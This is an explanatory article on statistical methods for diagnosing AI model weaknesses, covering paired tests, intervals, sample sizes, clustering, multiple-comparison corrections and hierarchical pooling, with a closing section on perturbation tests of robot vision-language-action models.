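Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about benchmarks with tens or hundreds of questions. Miller's invented example applies the usual formula to HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. With that many problems and a score near 84%, the formula's error is small. An axis with 30 items is well inside the range where Bowyer and colleagues are right, especially if the model gets most items right. They decline to name a size at which the central limit theorem becomes safe to use, because it depends on the data. The Wilson interval takes no extra work on a large benchmark anyway.

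### Comparing the same items twice

The testers mainly want to know whether the longer record caused the drop from 27 to 18. Both scores come from the same 30 base items, so the testers can compare each item with and without the change. This paired comparison uses information that comparing the two separate intervals would waste, and differences in difficulty between items add no noise to it.

Model C may have gone from right to wrong on nine items and from wrong to right on none, or it may have gone from right to wrong on twelve and from wrong to right on three. Both would produce the same totals.

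The exact McNemar test uses only the items whose result changed. If record length made no difference, each changed item would be as likely to have improved as to have got worse, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. When nine items changed and all got worse, the probability is (1/2)⁹ = 1/512. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives *p* = 0.004. When twelve got worse and three improved, the probability of three or fewer heads in 15 tosses is 576/32,768 = 0.0176, which doubles to *p* = 0.035.

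The drop is 30 points in both cases, but the evidence is stronger in the first because no item changed in the opposite direction. Fisher's exact test, which uses only the totals, gives a p-value of 0.015 for both. Pairing therefore helps when a model's results on the two versions of an item tend to agree, as they do in the first case.

Items with the same result both times don't show the direction of a change. In an example with 20 problems from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one earlier success. The significance test uses only those nine problems and gives *p* = 0.039.

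*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses an approximate version of the test to compare 27 prompt conditions on the same 164 coding problems. This version divides the squared difference between losses and gains by their sum. Three losses and no gains give 9/3 = 3, which corresponds to *p* = 0.08. The exact test gives *p* = 0.25, so the approximate *p* is far too small when so few items change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule of using the exact test when fewer than 25 items changed.

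The exact test is slightly too cautious. Its *p*-value can't go below 0.05 unless at least six items change, because five losses and no gains give 0.0625. A variant called mid-*p* counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the *p*-value in that case to 0.031. Arawjo recommends it for tests with 15 to 100 items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that in simulations with 500 items, mid-*p* typically detected a real difference 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact test.

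### "No significant drop" is not robustness

Model C's true success rate also falls by ten points, from 90% to 80%, when the calculation has four steps. Suppose the results on the 30 items match these rates exactly, so the score falls from 27 to 24, with three items lost and none gained. The exact test gives *p* = 0.25, and a careless tester would wrongly report that extra steps do not affect Model C.

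A test with 30 items will usually miss a real ten-point drop. If a change breaks each item with probability 10% and fixes none, the testers need at least six items to break for *p* to fall below 0.05, which will happen only 7% of the time. The chance of detection rises to 57% for a 20-point drop and 92% for a 30-point drop.

An interval for the size of the drop prevents this mistake. Arawjo's simulations favoured one by Bonett and Price for paired pass-or-fail results. It adds one to the number of losses, one to the number of gains and two to the number of items. If *u* = (losses + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *v* = (gains + 1)/(*n* + 2), the interval for the drop is

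*u* − *v* ± 1.96 × √[(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²)/(*n* + 2)].

For the shop's 30 items:

| Items lost | Items gained | Observed drop | Exact *p* | 95% interval for the true drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 30 points | 0.004 | 10 to 46 points |
| 12 | 3 | 30 points | 0.035 | 5 to 51 points |
| 3 | 0 | 10 points | 0.25 | −4 to 23 points |
| 0 | 0 | none | 1 | −9 to 9 points |

A negative number means an improvement. The third row is compatible with both a small improvement and a 23-point drop, which would be a serious weakness. Even if no result changes, the interval includes drops of up to nine points.

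Testers can claim robustness only if the whole interval lies below the largest drop they decided beforehand to ignore. If the shop can tolerate a drop of five points, it needs at least 54 items, and 54 is enough only if no result changes.

The Bonett-Price interval seems the better choice for paired data from a test like the shop's. In Arawjo's simulations, it had better worst-case coverage and better control of false alarms than the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo tested a wider variety of data than Bowyer and colleagues did, including samples from real benchmark results, and the Bonett-Price formula fits in a spreadsheet.

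Larger tests can also be inconclusive. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports a comparison of two methods for answering questions about long videos. Of 200 questions, 18 were answered correctly only by one method and 17 only by the other. This near-tie doesn't rule out a real difference between the methods, because the smallest difference the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 8.3 points.

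### How many items does a drop require?

The chance of detecting a real effect is called power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Before running a paired test, they can estimate the number of items from a formula that Kotawala recommends:

*N* = 7.85 × (share of items that change − drop²) / drop².

The drop is a proportion, so ten points is 0.10. The constant, 7.85, comes from requiring 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If 10% of items go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right, the number of items needed is *N* = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.01)/0.01 ≈ 71.

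The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, and the exact test needs a few more items. The table assumes that the items are independent, that testers run each item once with the change and once without it, and that they examine only one axis, since testing several would raise the chance of a false alarm.

| True drop | None gained, formula | None gained, exact test | 5% of items gained, formula |
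|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 71 | 78 | 150 |
| 20 points | 32 | 39 | 52 |
| 30 points | 19 | 25 | 28 |

Gains increase the number of items required most when the drop is small. In the last column, a ten-point drop means the model loses 15% of the items and gains 5%, which doubles the number required compared with a ten-point drop without gains. Gains can come from ordinary variation between runs, even if the perturbation doesn't really help.

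Thirty items are therefore enough to find a large weakness on one axis, but far too few to find a ten-point one. Miller calculates that, under one set of plausible assumptions, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions.

Pairing usually saves a lot of work. Kotawala reanalysed 40 comparisons between open models on four benchmarks. Using the pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15 in the median case. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula also assumes pairing.)

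### What counts as one observation?

The shop could get 30 results with less work by writing ten base items and wording each one three ways. But if Model C can't handle a particular order, it will probably fail on all three wordings. Because results from the same base item resemble one another (they are clustered), the intervals above would be too narrow.

Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of the variation in results that lies between base items. It is 1 if versions of the same item always give the same result, and 0 if their results are no more alike than those of versions of different items. With *m* versions of each item, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

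In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each grade-school word problem from a template. A small mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual interval was about equally wide in both cases, but it contained the score for the whole pool 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

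Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation (*ρ* ≈ 0.74). If the shop's wordings were that similar, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.74 = 2.48, and its 30 results would give about as much information as 12 independent ones. Writing more variants would hardly help, since Qiu calculates that going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

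Not all groups matter this much. Qiu also analysed SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Which repository a task came from explained a median of only 3.4% of the variation in whether a system solved it. The shop could probably ignore that several items came from the same week's orders, but not that they came from the same order.

In a paired comparison, testers need the within-group correlation of the *changes* in score, which can differ from that of the scores themselves. Kotawala gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subjects, in which one model led its neighbour in the rankings by 6.6 points. Detecting that lead would take an estimated 432 questions if the questions were independent. Because the lead was concentrated in particular subjects, the estimate rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. A perturbation that lowered scores on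 refunds but not elsewhere could similarly require more items to detect.

Repeated runs of the same prompt are also clustered. If Model C attempts each of 30 items five times, the 150 results still come from only 30 items. With *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so an interval that treated all 150 results as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

Repeating runs is still useful because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. Using *k* runs per item multiplies the width of the interval by √[(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*], which never falls below √*ρ*. For *ρ* = 0.5, five runs reduce the width by 23%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than 29%. Five times as many items would reduce it by 55%. Engineers at Indeed, a job-search company, suggest starting with three or five runs per item if the budget allows.

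In one of Miller's examples, which compares two models on 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller warns against reducing randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested and can even make scores vary more between questions.

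Taking a majority vote over the runs also changes what the test measures. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question and there are two possible answers, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. The 78% figure is correct for a product that takes votes, but the shop's assistant answers each customer once, so the relevant figure is 70%.

### Resampling whole base items

To allow for clustering, testers can resample whole base items. They draw 30 base items at random from their 30, with replacement, and include every version and run of each item drawn. They calculate the drop in this sample, repeat this several thousand times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In Indeed's simulations with 100 to 400 inputs, the share of these intervals that contained the true value was within about a percentage point of 95%. Also resampling the runs within each input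 made the intervals too wide, because it counted the model's randomness twice.

Resampling works less well with few base items, because it can only reuse the ones in the sample. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling whole templates had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals in general for fewer than 100 items. With 30 base items, the shop's resampled interval will probably be somewhat too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's formula for clustered standard errors also fell short in small samples, so it doesn't solve the problem.

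Testers can instead use an estimate of *ρ* from earlier results. Qiu estimated it from 15 other source questions, then multiplied the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, this raised coverage from 54% to 93%. The correction didn't work as well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Clustering depends on the model as well as the test, so an estimate from one model may be wrong for another.

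If the shop only wants to know whether longer records hurt performance, it can use a simpler test. For each base item, the testers average the results over all wordings and runs, separately for the short and long records. They then count how many base items got worse with the long record and how many got better, and apply the coin-toss calculation to those two counts. This ignores the size of each change, but it needs no estimate of *ρ*, because each base item counts once however many times the model attempted it.

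## How can many axes be compared without inventing weaknesses?

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time when a change does no harm. Suppose the shop tests a model on seven axes, none of which affects it. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁷ = 0.70, so the chance of at least one is 30%. With ten such models, the shop would run 70 tests and could expect 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 false alarms, each of which would appear in its report as a weakness the model doesn't have.

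The shop's real figures would be somewhat lower. With few items, the exact McNemar test produces fewer false alarms than its threshold allows, and tests that share base items tend to produce false alarms together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers the six possible comparisons between four equally good models. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 26% if the comparisons were independent, but it was about 19% in a simulation. Sharing items makes false alarms cluster but doesn't reduce their average number.

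### Two ways to correct for many tests

Suppose Model C takes the test with 30 base items and seven changes, and these are its results:

| Change | Items lost / gained | Drop in points | Exact *p* | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer record | 9 / 0 | 30 | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Similar order numbers | 8 / 0 | 27 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| Irrelevant remark by the customer | 7 / 0 | 23 | 0.016 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
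| Typing errors | 6 / 0 | 20 | 0.031 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| More calculation steps | 3 / 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| Different date format | 2 / 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| Reworded request | 0 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, the testers would report the first four axes as weaknesses. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.0071 for each *p*-value, and only the longer record has a *p*-value below that limit.

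The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects:

1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/7. If it is larger than that, stop and report nothing.
3. Otherwise report that axis, and compare the next *p*-value with 0.05/6, the one after with 0.05/5, and so on.
4. Stop at the first *p*-value above its limit. Report neither that axis nor any after it.

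Each time the testers accept an axis as a real weakness, one fewer axis could be a false alarm, so the limits can relax. Here the testers accept the longer record and the similar order numbers as real weaknesses, then stop at the irrelevant remark. The procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, however the tests are related.

False-discovery control has the looser aim of limiting the average share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the testers find the last *p*-value in the sorted list that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/7, then report its axis and every axis above it. This adds a third weakness, the irrelevant remark.

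The Holm correction suits a short list of axes where each reported weakness will cost money or appear in public. False-discovery control is better for screening dozens of axes when a second test will follow. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to all 166 of its tests, and 77 remained significant. If 5% of those were false positives, there would be about four, but the procedure doesn't identify which. Its guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related, and a positive relation is plausible when they share items.

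In real data, too, the number of significant results can fall as the correction gets stricter. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes a programme for premature babies at eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without correction, six with false-discovery control and five with Bonferroni.

Testers have to count every comparison they made, including any they don't report. *evalci* (2026) ranks nine models on a knowledge test and highlights the eight gaps between adjacent models, but corrects for all 36 pairs because a ranking implies a claim about each pair. Kotawala recommends declaring the set of comparisons before seeing any *p*-values. Otherwise testers can easily choose whichever set keeps their preferred result significant.

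Correction also raises the number of items needed. For seven tests at the strictest limit, the constant in Kotawala's sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to about 12.5, so detecting a ten-point drop with no gains takes about 113 items instead of 71. Some of this increase is avoidable. Arawjo found that basic corrections are too strict when comparisons share items, and recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to estimate how the tests vary together. The procedure is unstable below 30 items. For intervals, Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction, which widens all seven so that they all contain their true drops at the same time in about 95% of cases. The interval for the longer record then runs from 4 to 53 points instead of from 10 to 46.

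### Why the worst axis looks worse than it is

Suppose a model is equally weak on all seven axes. Each change has a 10% chance of breaking any given item and fixes none. With 30 items per axis and independent results, the largest of the seven observed drops will average about 18 points and the smallest about 3. A reader would see a serious weakness on one axis and near-perfect strength on another, although the difference is due to chance.

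The axis with the largest observed drop is the one most likely to combine a real weakness with bad luck, so its observed drop overstates the true drop on average. Reporting only significant results increases the overstatement. The exact test needs at least six changed items to reach significance, so any significant result for this model would show a drop of 20 points or more, at least twice the true drop.

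The Holm correction sets a stricter standard for which axes testers report, but the drop they report for each is still inflated. Testers can correct this by rerunning the worst axis on new base items and reporting the second result.

### Comparing two axes directly

In the table, the longer record has a significant effect (*p* = 0.004) and the extra steps don't (*p* = 0.25). Neither test compares the two effects, so these results don't show that Model C is more sensitive to length than to steps.

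Andrew Gelman gives an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, which is far from significant. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman points out that even *p* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.2 from two identical experiments are compatible with the same underlying effect.

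If the two axes use different base items, the testers should again subtract one drop from the other and combine the standard errors. The shop can make a better comparison because both axes use the same 30 items. The drop for length is the base score minus the long-record score, and the drop for steps is the base score minus the four-step score, so the base score cancels when the testers subtract one drop from the other. They can therefore run a McNemar test on the two altered versions, counting the items that the model gets wrong only with the long record and those it gets wrong only with extra steps.

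The *p*-value for the difference between the 30-point drop from length and the 10-point drop from extra steps depends on which items failed. If the three items lost to extra steps are among the nine lost to length, six items fail only with the long record and none fail only with extra steps, which gives *p* = 0.03. If the two sets don't overlap, nine items fail only with the long record and three fail only with extra steps, which gives *p* = 0.15.

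Seven axes make 21 such pairs, so comparing them all also requires correction. Arawjo suggests Shaffer's procedure for this. It is less strict than Holm's because the comparisons constrain one another. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. Testers who care about only one pair should name it in advance and test only that pair.

### Why interactions need so much data

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the noise from both. Suppose the shop divides *N* independent runs equally among four cells (short or long record, one step or four), and each run's result has standard deviation *σ*.

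The main effect of length is the difference between the average of *N*/2 runs and the average of another *N*/2. Each average has variance *σ*²/(*N*/2), so the difference has variance 4*σ*²/*N* and standard error 2*σ*/√*N*.

The interaction combines four cell averages, each from *N*/4 runs. Each average has variance 4*σ*²/*N*, and the four variances add up to 16*σ*²/*N*. Its standard error is therefore 4*σ*/√*N*, twice that of the main effect.

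Halving a standard error takes four times the data. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times as many runs for the same power. If it is half as large, it needs 4² = 16 times as many. (Yates's convention of halving the interaction doesn't help, because it halves the effect along with the error.)

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman shows how much depends on the interaction's size. The main effect is 20 in each of these cases:

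| Effect at one level of the other axis | Effect at the other level | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same |

Gelman's default guess is that a typical interaction is half the size of the main effect. This guess comes from experience with psychology and medicine, and nobody has established that it holds for AI models. In the shop's case, the interaction is less than half the main effect. Model C's main effect of length is 35 points and its interaction with steps is 10, so estimating the interaction equally well takes (2 × 3.5)² = 49 times as much data. Reaching 80% power takes about 2,300 independent runs for the interaction, compared with about 47 for the main effect. Using the same base items in every cell would lower both numbers.

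*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* classifies interactions by whether the second factor reverses an effect, removes it or only weakens it. Reversals are the easiest to detect. They are also crossover interactions, which survive a change of scale, so they are the most informative about how a model works. Weakening takes a much larger sample to detect. In a worked example on the psychology blog Data Colada, a two-cell study of 100 people needs a follow-up with 800 people to test whether a second factor cuts the effect by 70%.

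A study with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. When such an interaction is significant, its estimate is on average more than three times too big. Testers with 30 items should therefore report an interaction as an estimate with its wide interval, rather than search the 21 pairs for significant ones.

### Pulling noisy estimates toward the group

Corrections such as Holm's require stronger evidence for each drop without changing its estimated size. A hierarchical model treats the true drops on the seven axes as draws from one distribution and pulls each estimate toward the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between treating the axes as unrelated and treating them as identical.

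Let *m* be the average drop, *s* the standard error of each observed drop, and *τ* the standard deviation of the true drops across axes. In the simplest model,

pooled drop = *m* + [*τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)] × (observed drop − *m*).

The fraction in brackets is near 1 when the data are precise or the axes really differ, so the estimate hardly changes. It is near 0 when noise alone could explain the spread.

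In the shop's table, the average drop is 16 points, and the seven drops have a variance of about 139. The standard errors differ but are typically about 8 points, so noise accounts for about 8² = 64 of the variance. The remaining 75 is the estimate of *τ*², and the fraction is 75/139 = 0.54. The 30-point drop for longer records becomes 16 + 0.54 × 14 ≈ 24. The drop for extra steps changes from 10 to 13, and the drop for rewording from 0 to 7.

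For the model with seven equal weaknesses, the spread of observed drops would usually be about what noise alone produces, so the estimate of *τ*² would be close to zero. All seven drops would then move to about 10, the correct value.

Gelman and colleagues argue that this makes most corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. In their best-known example, eight schools coached pupils for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Pooling reduced the largest estimated gain from 28 points, with a standard error of 15, to 11 points. They also simulated schools whose true effects differed slightly. Ordinary comparisons found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With the hierarchical model, the figures were 5% and 89%.

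Gelman and colleagues also object to the premise of the usual corrections, that the true effects may all be exactly zero. Two schools, or two axes, are never exactly alike, so the errors that matter are getting the direction of a difference wrong or its size badly wrong. This is persuasive for changes such as longer records, which nearly always have some effect, but less so for a trivial change in date format. They accept that a classical correction may be reasonable where true effects are close to zero.

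Pooling can also make estimates less accurate. In the shop's example, we set Model C's true drops for length, steps and wording at 30, 10 and 0, and pooling moved all three estimates away from those values because the invented results had no sampling error. Real results do have sampling error, and pooling then makes the estimates more accurate on average across the axes, though not on every axis. If a model has one severe weakness and six trivial ones, pooling will understate the severe one, which the testers most need to find.

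### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, applies hierarchical models to AI evaluation and provides software for fitting them. In the basic version, each group of questions has its own success rate, and the number of correct answers in the group follows a binomial distribution. The log-odds of these rates follow a normal distribution, whose mean and spread the software estimates from the data and a prior. Further layers can nest subjects within domains and domains within models.

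The first of three demonstrations estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, whereas the statistical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domain estimates. The second demonstration compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and finds much the same differences as ordinary *t*-tests, as the pooling formula predicts for groups of hundreds or thousands of questions.

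The third is closer to a diagnostic test. Four models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, and two of them ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed, which a binomial distribution fits badly. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, and it fitted better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. The models are old, but the statistical finding still holds. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, also found more variation between repeated runs than a binomial model allows, on a mathematics test and a test of tool use.

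Pooling protects against invented weaknesses only among the effects that the model pools, and only if those effects belong together. Luettgau and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons on the grounds that one model estimates everything at once. Pooling assumes that the testers had no reason beforehand to expect one axis to be worse than another, and the shop could hardly claim this about long records and date formats. It could instead pool similar axes in separate groups, or include the severity of each change in the model, so that each estimate moves toward the value expected at its severity.

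The estimates also depend on the prior, which in the first two demonstrations assumes that groups differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Thousands of answers easily outweigh that assumption, but 30 items per axis wouldn't, so a team that copied the setting could shrink its estimate of a real weakness almost to zero.

Their rule of declaring two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's is also risky with small samples. An interval from ten items is so wide that it will contain many others. The interval for the difference between the two models is a safer guide.

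Later studies support the general approach. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applied HiBayES to tests of agents that varied tool access, prompts, temperature and token limit. The best-fitting model included an interaction between model and temperature, and adding a further layer of grouping made the fit slightly worse. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. However, shrinkage makes estimates more stable even when it doesn't make them more accurate.

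### Edits chosen after seeing failures

No correction can make a test valid if the testers chose its edits because the model failed on them. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, shows how large the distortion can be. Researchers searched for small edits to multiple-choice questions that would change one target model's answers but not those of several reference models. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B each served as the target in turn. Each target's accuracy fell by 0.38 to 0.44, while the reference models lost at most 0.04.

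The reference models' small loss is expected, because the search rejected edits that affected them. Models that played no part in the search are a better control, and they lost at most 0.10, so the edits exploited something particular to each target. On inspection, Qwen was more often affected by crude substitutions that damaged a question's technical terms, and Gemma by milder ones such as near-synonyms and changes of capitalisation.

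Any of the three models could thus look uniquely fragile, depending on who chose the edits. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from an earlier search of this kind. The failures are real, and finding them helps developers fix them, but a drop of 0.4 is not an estimate of how often an ordinary edit would cause a failure.

Testers can make the same mistake without an elaborate search. Suppose a model fails on 5% of paraphrases at random. If the testers try ten paraphrases of each item and keep the worst result, about 40% of items (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will have at least one failure.

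Choosing base items by their results can also invent a weakness, though less obviously. Testers often keep only the items that a model got right, since only those can get worse. If the model has a 90% chance of getting any item right, its score on the kept items will fall from 100% to about 90% on the next run, even if the items are unchanged. Rerunning the unaltered items shows how much of the drop on the altered ones comes from selection.

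Testers may still use failures to decide what to test, but they should then write a general rule for the edit, apply it to new items and count every result.

### Matching severity

A 20-point drop from a mild change and a 20-point drop from a severe one don't indicate equal weaknesses. The shop's long record has ten times as many orders as the short one, while the longer calculation has four times as many steps. If the testers had used twenty orders in the long record instead of fifty, record length might have looked like the lesser problem.

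Counting how much text has changed doesn't reliably measure how severe a change is. *perturber* (2026) reports that a model's answer can change when a space is doubled, or when one word is swapped for a similar-looking one, which leaves the number of tokens the same. The net score is no better a measure, because these word swaps changed around fifty of each model's answers but barely moved any model's accuracy.

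To build a dose scale, testers apply each change at several levels. *LANTERN* (2026) adds typing errors at increasing rates, up to 50%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the small model Gemma-2-2B stayed close to its original score even at 50%, though that score may have been too low to fall much. Testers can use such a curve to report the dose at which success falls below, say, 80%, and compare models on the same axis. Some robot benchmarks also grade their changes by difficulty.

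Comparing axes requires a common unit, since orders can't be converted into calculation steps. One option is to measure each change by how much it lowers the scores of a fixed set of reference models, as ImageNet-C does with AlexNet. The shop could set each change at the level where its reference models lose ten points on average. If Model C then loses 30 points on length and 10 on steps, it is unusually weak on length. The result depends on the reference models, so the testers should name them.

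Another option is to weight each drop by how often customers trigger it. Suppose 2% of customers have around fifty orders and 15% ask about totals that take four steps. A 30-point drop on length then causes 0.30 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 6 extra failures per thousand customers, while a 10-point drop on steps causes 15. A shop deciding what to repair first should therefore start with the steps, but a researcher who wants to know what is unusual about Model C should use the reference models.

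### What to fix before testing

Most of these choices are harmless if the testers make them before seeing any results. For the shop, the plan could fit on one page:

- The seven axes, with the levels of each and the reason for choosing them, such as the share of customers affected.
- The script or written rule that makes each edit. Reviewers who haven't seen any model's answers may reject an edit that makes no sense, but nobody may drop one later.
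- 120 base items drawn at random from real orders, without regard to which ones Model C gets right. This gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop at the strictest Holm limit, provided that the changes fix almost no items.
- Eight tests, corrected together by Holm's method: one for each axis, and one that compares length directly with steps.
- One interaction, length with steps, which the testers will report as an interval without a test.
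- The largest drop that the shop is willing to call harmless, say five points.
- Another 40 base items, which nobody runs until the first results are in, for measuring the worst axis again.

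## What have robot tests with separate perturbations shown?

Simulated robots suit diagnostic testing because a tester can move a camera or repaint a wall without changing anything else in the scene. Researchers use them to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and output a series of movements for a robot arm and gripper. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, from 2024, learned from more than 970,000 of these recordings. It divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps and predicts them much as a language model predicts words. A successor, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts several movements at once.

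LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023, is a standard test for these models. It has four suites of ten tasks each. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the Spatial suite varies where the objects are, and the Object suite varies which objects are present. The Goal suite keeps both the same and varies what the robot has to do, and the Long suite combines all of these in tasks with several stages. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of its attempts, and several other models score above 94%. The scores are high partly because LIBERO uses identical instructions in training and testing, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERO-Para*.

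### Seven changes to the same tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered LIBERO's tasks along seven axes and tested ten models. The axes have 21 components between them. The lighting axis, for example, has separate components for the light's colour, its direction, highlights and shadows. The final benchmark contains 10,030 altered tasks, and Fei and colleagues presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. OpenVLA-OFT had this failure profile in their first round of tests:

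| Axis | What changes | Success | Drop from 97.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | textures of walls, floor and table | 92.4% | 4.7 points |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8% | 11.3 |
| Language | wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 15.6 |
| Layout | extra objects, or a moved target object | 77.1% | 20.0 |
| Noise | blur or fog in the images | 76.7% | 20.4 |
| Camera | position and angle of the outside camera | 59.7% | 37.4 |
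| Robot start | the arm's joint angles at the beginning | 37.2% | 59.9 |

The other models had similar trouble. On average across all ten models, moving the camera lowered scores by 62 points and changing the starting position lowered them by 60. No other type of perturbation lowered the average by more than 40 points.

Fei and colleagues attribute the drop on robot start to poor reasoning about how the arm moves. This may be part of the cause, but changing the starting position also tests other capabilities. OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, so moving the arm changes the camera's view. A version without the wrist camera did somewhat better from unfamiliar starting positions, at 43.7%. The models had also learned by imitating demonstrations, and a model that has mostly memorised a path will fail from a new starting point even if it perceives the scene correctly.

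The layout axis combines two changes: adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target object. When Fei and colleagues separated them, the added objects barely affected five of the models, including Physical Intelligence's π0, but moving the target caused a large drop in performance. The combined layout score would not have shown this difference. Evidently, those models could ignore clutter but had learned where to reach better than they had learned which object to reach for.

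### Why rewording did so little damage

Fei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the instructions. Some rewrites added irrelevant remarks, and others replaced object names with descriptions, such as "flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. The average drop across the ten models was 25.3 points, the second smallest of the seven axes. A tester might have concluded from this result alone that the models understood language well.

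The models could have succeeded without understanding the instructions, either by picking out a few keywords or by ignoring the instructions and working out the task from the scene. Fei and colleagues thought the keyword explanation unlikely, because even rewrites that replaced the keywords did little harm. To test whether the models needed language at all, they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed.

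They then changed the goal so that the correct action changed too, as a test of understanding requires. The scene stayed the same, but the instruction asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all of the recorded cases they examined, the robot picked up the original object and put it in the basket. This mostly rules out the possibility that the robot understood the new request but failed because it had never practised reaching for the new object.

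The blank instruction shows that the model can do these tasks without language, but a model that understands language might also guess the task correctly without an instruction. Replacing the goal shows that OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene rather than the instruction when the two conflict.

These models may still be able to use language. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped instructions in two kinds of scene. When only the instruction identified the task, a robot policy followed the swapped instruction in 97% of trials. When the layout identified the task, a policy with the same architecture did so in 0%. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene gave almost the same split, 98% and 0%. It could follow instructions but had learned to ignore them where the layout made them redundant. The newer π0.5, also from Physical Intelligence, followed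 the swapped instruction in 28% of the trials and completed neither task in 42%, so the tendency to ignore instructions varies between models.

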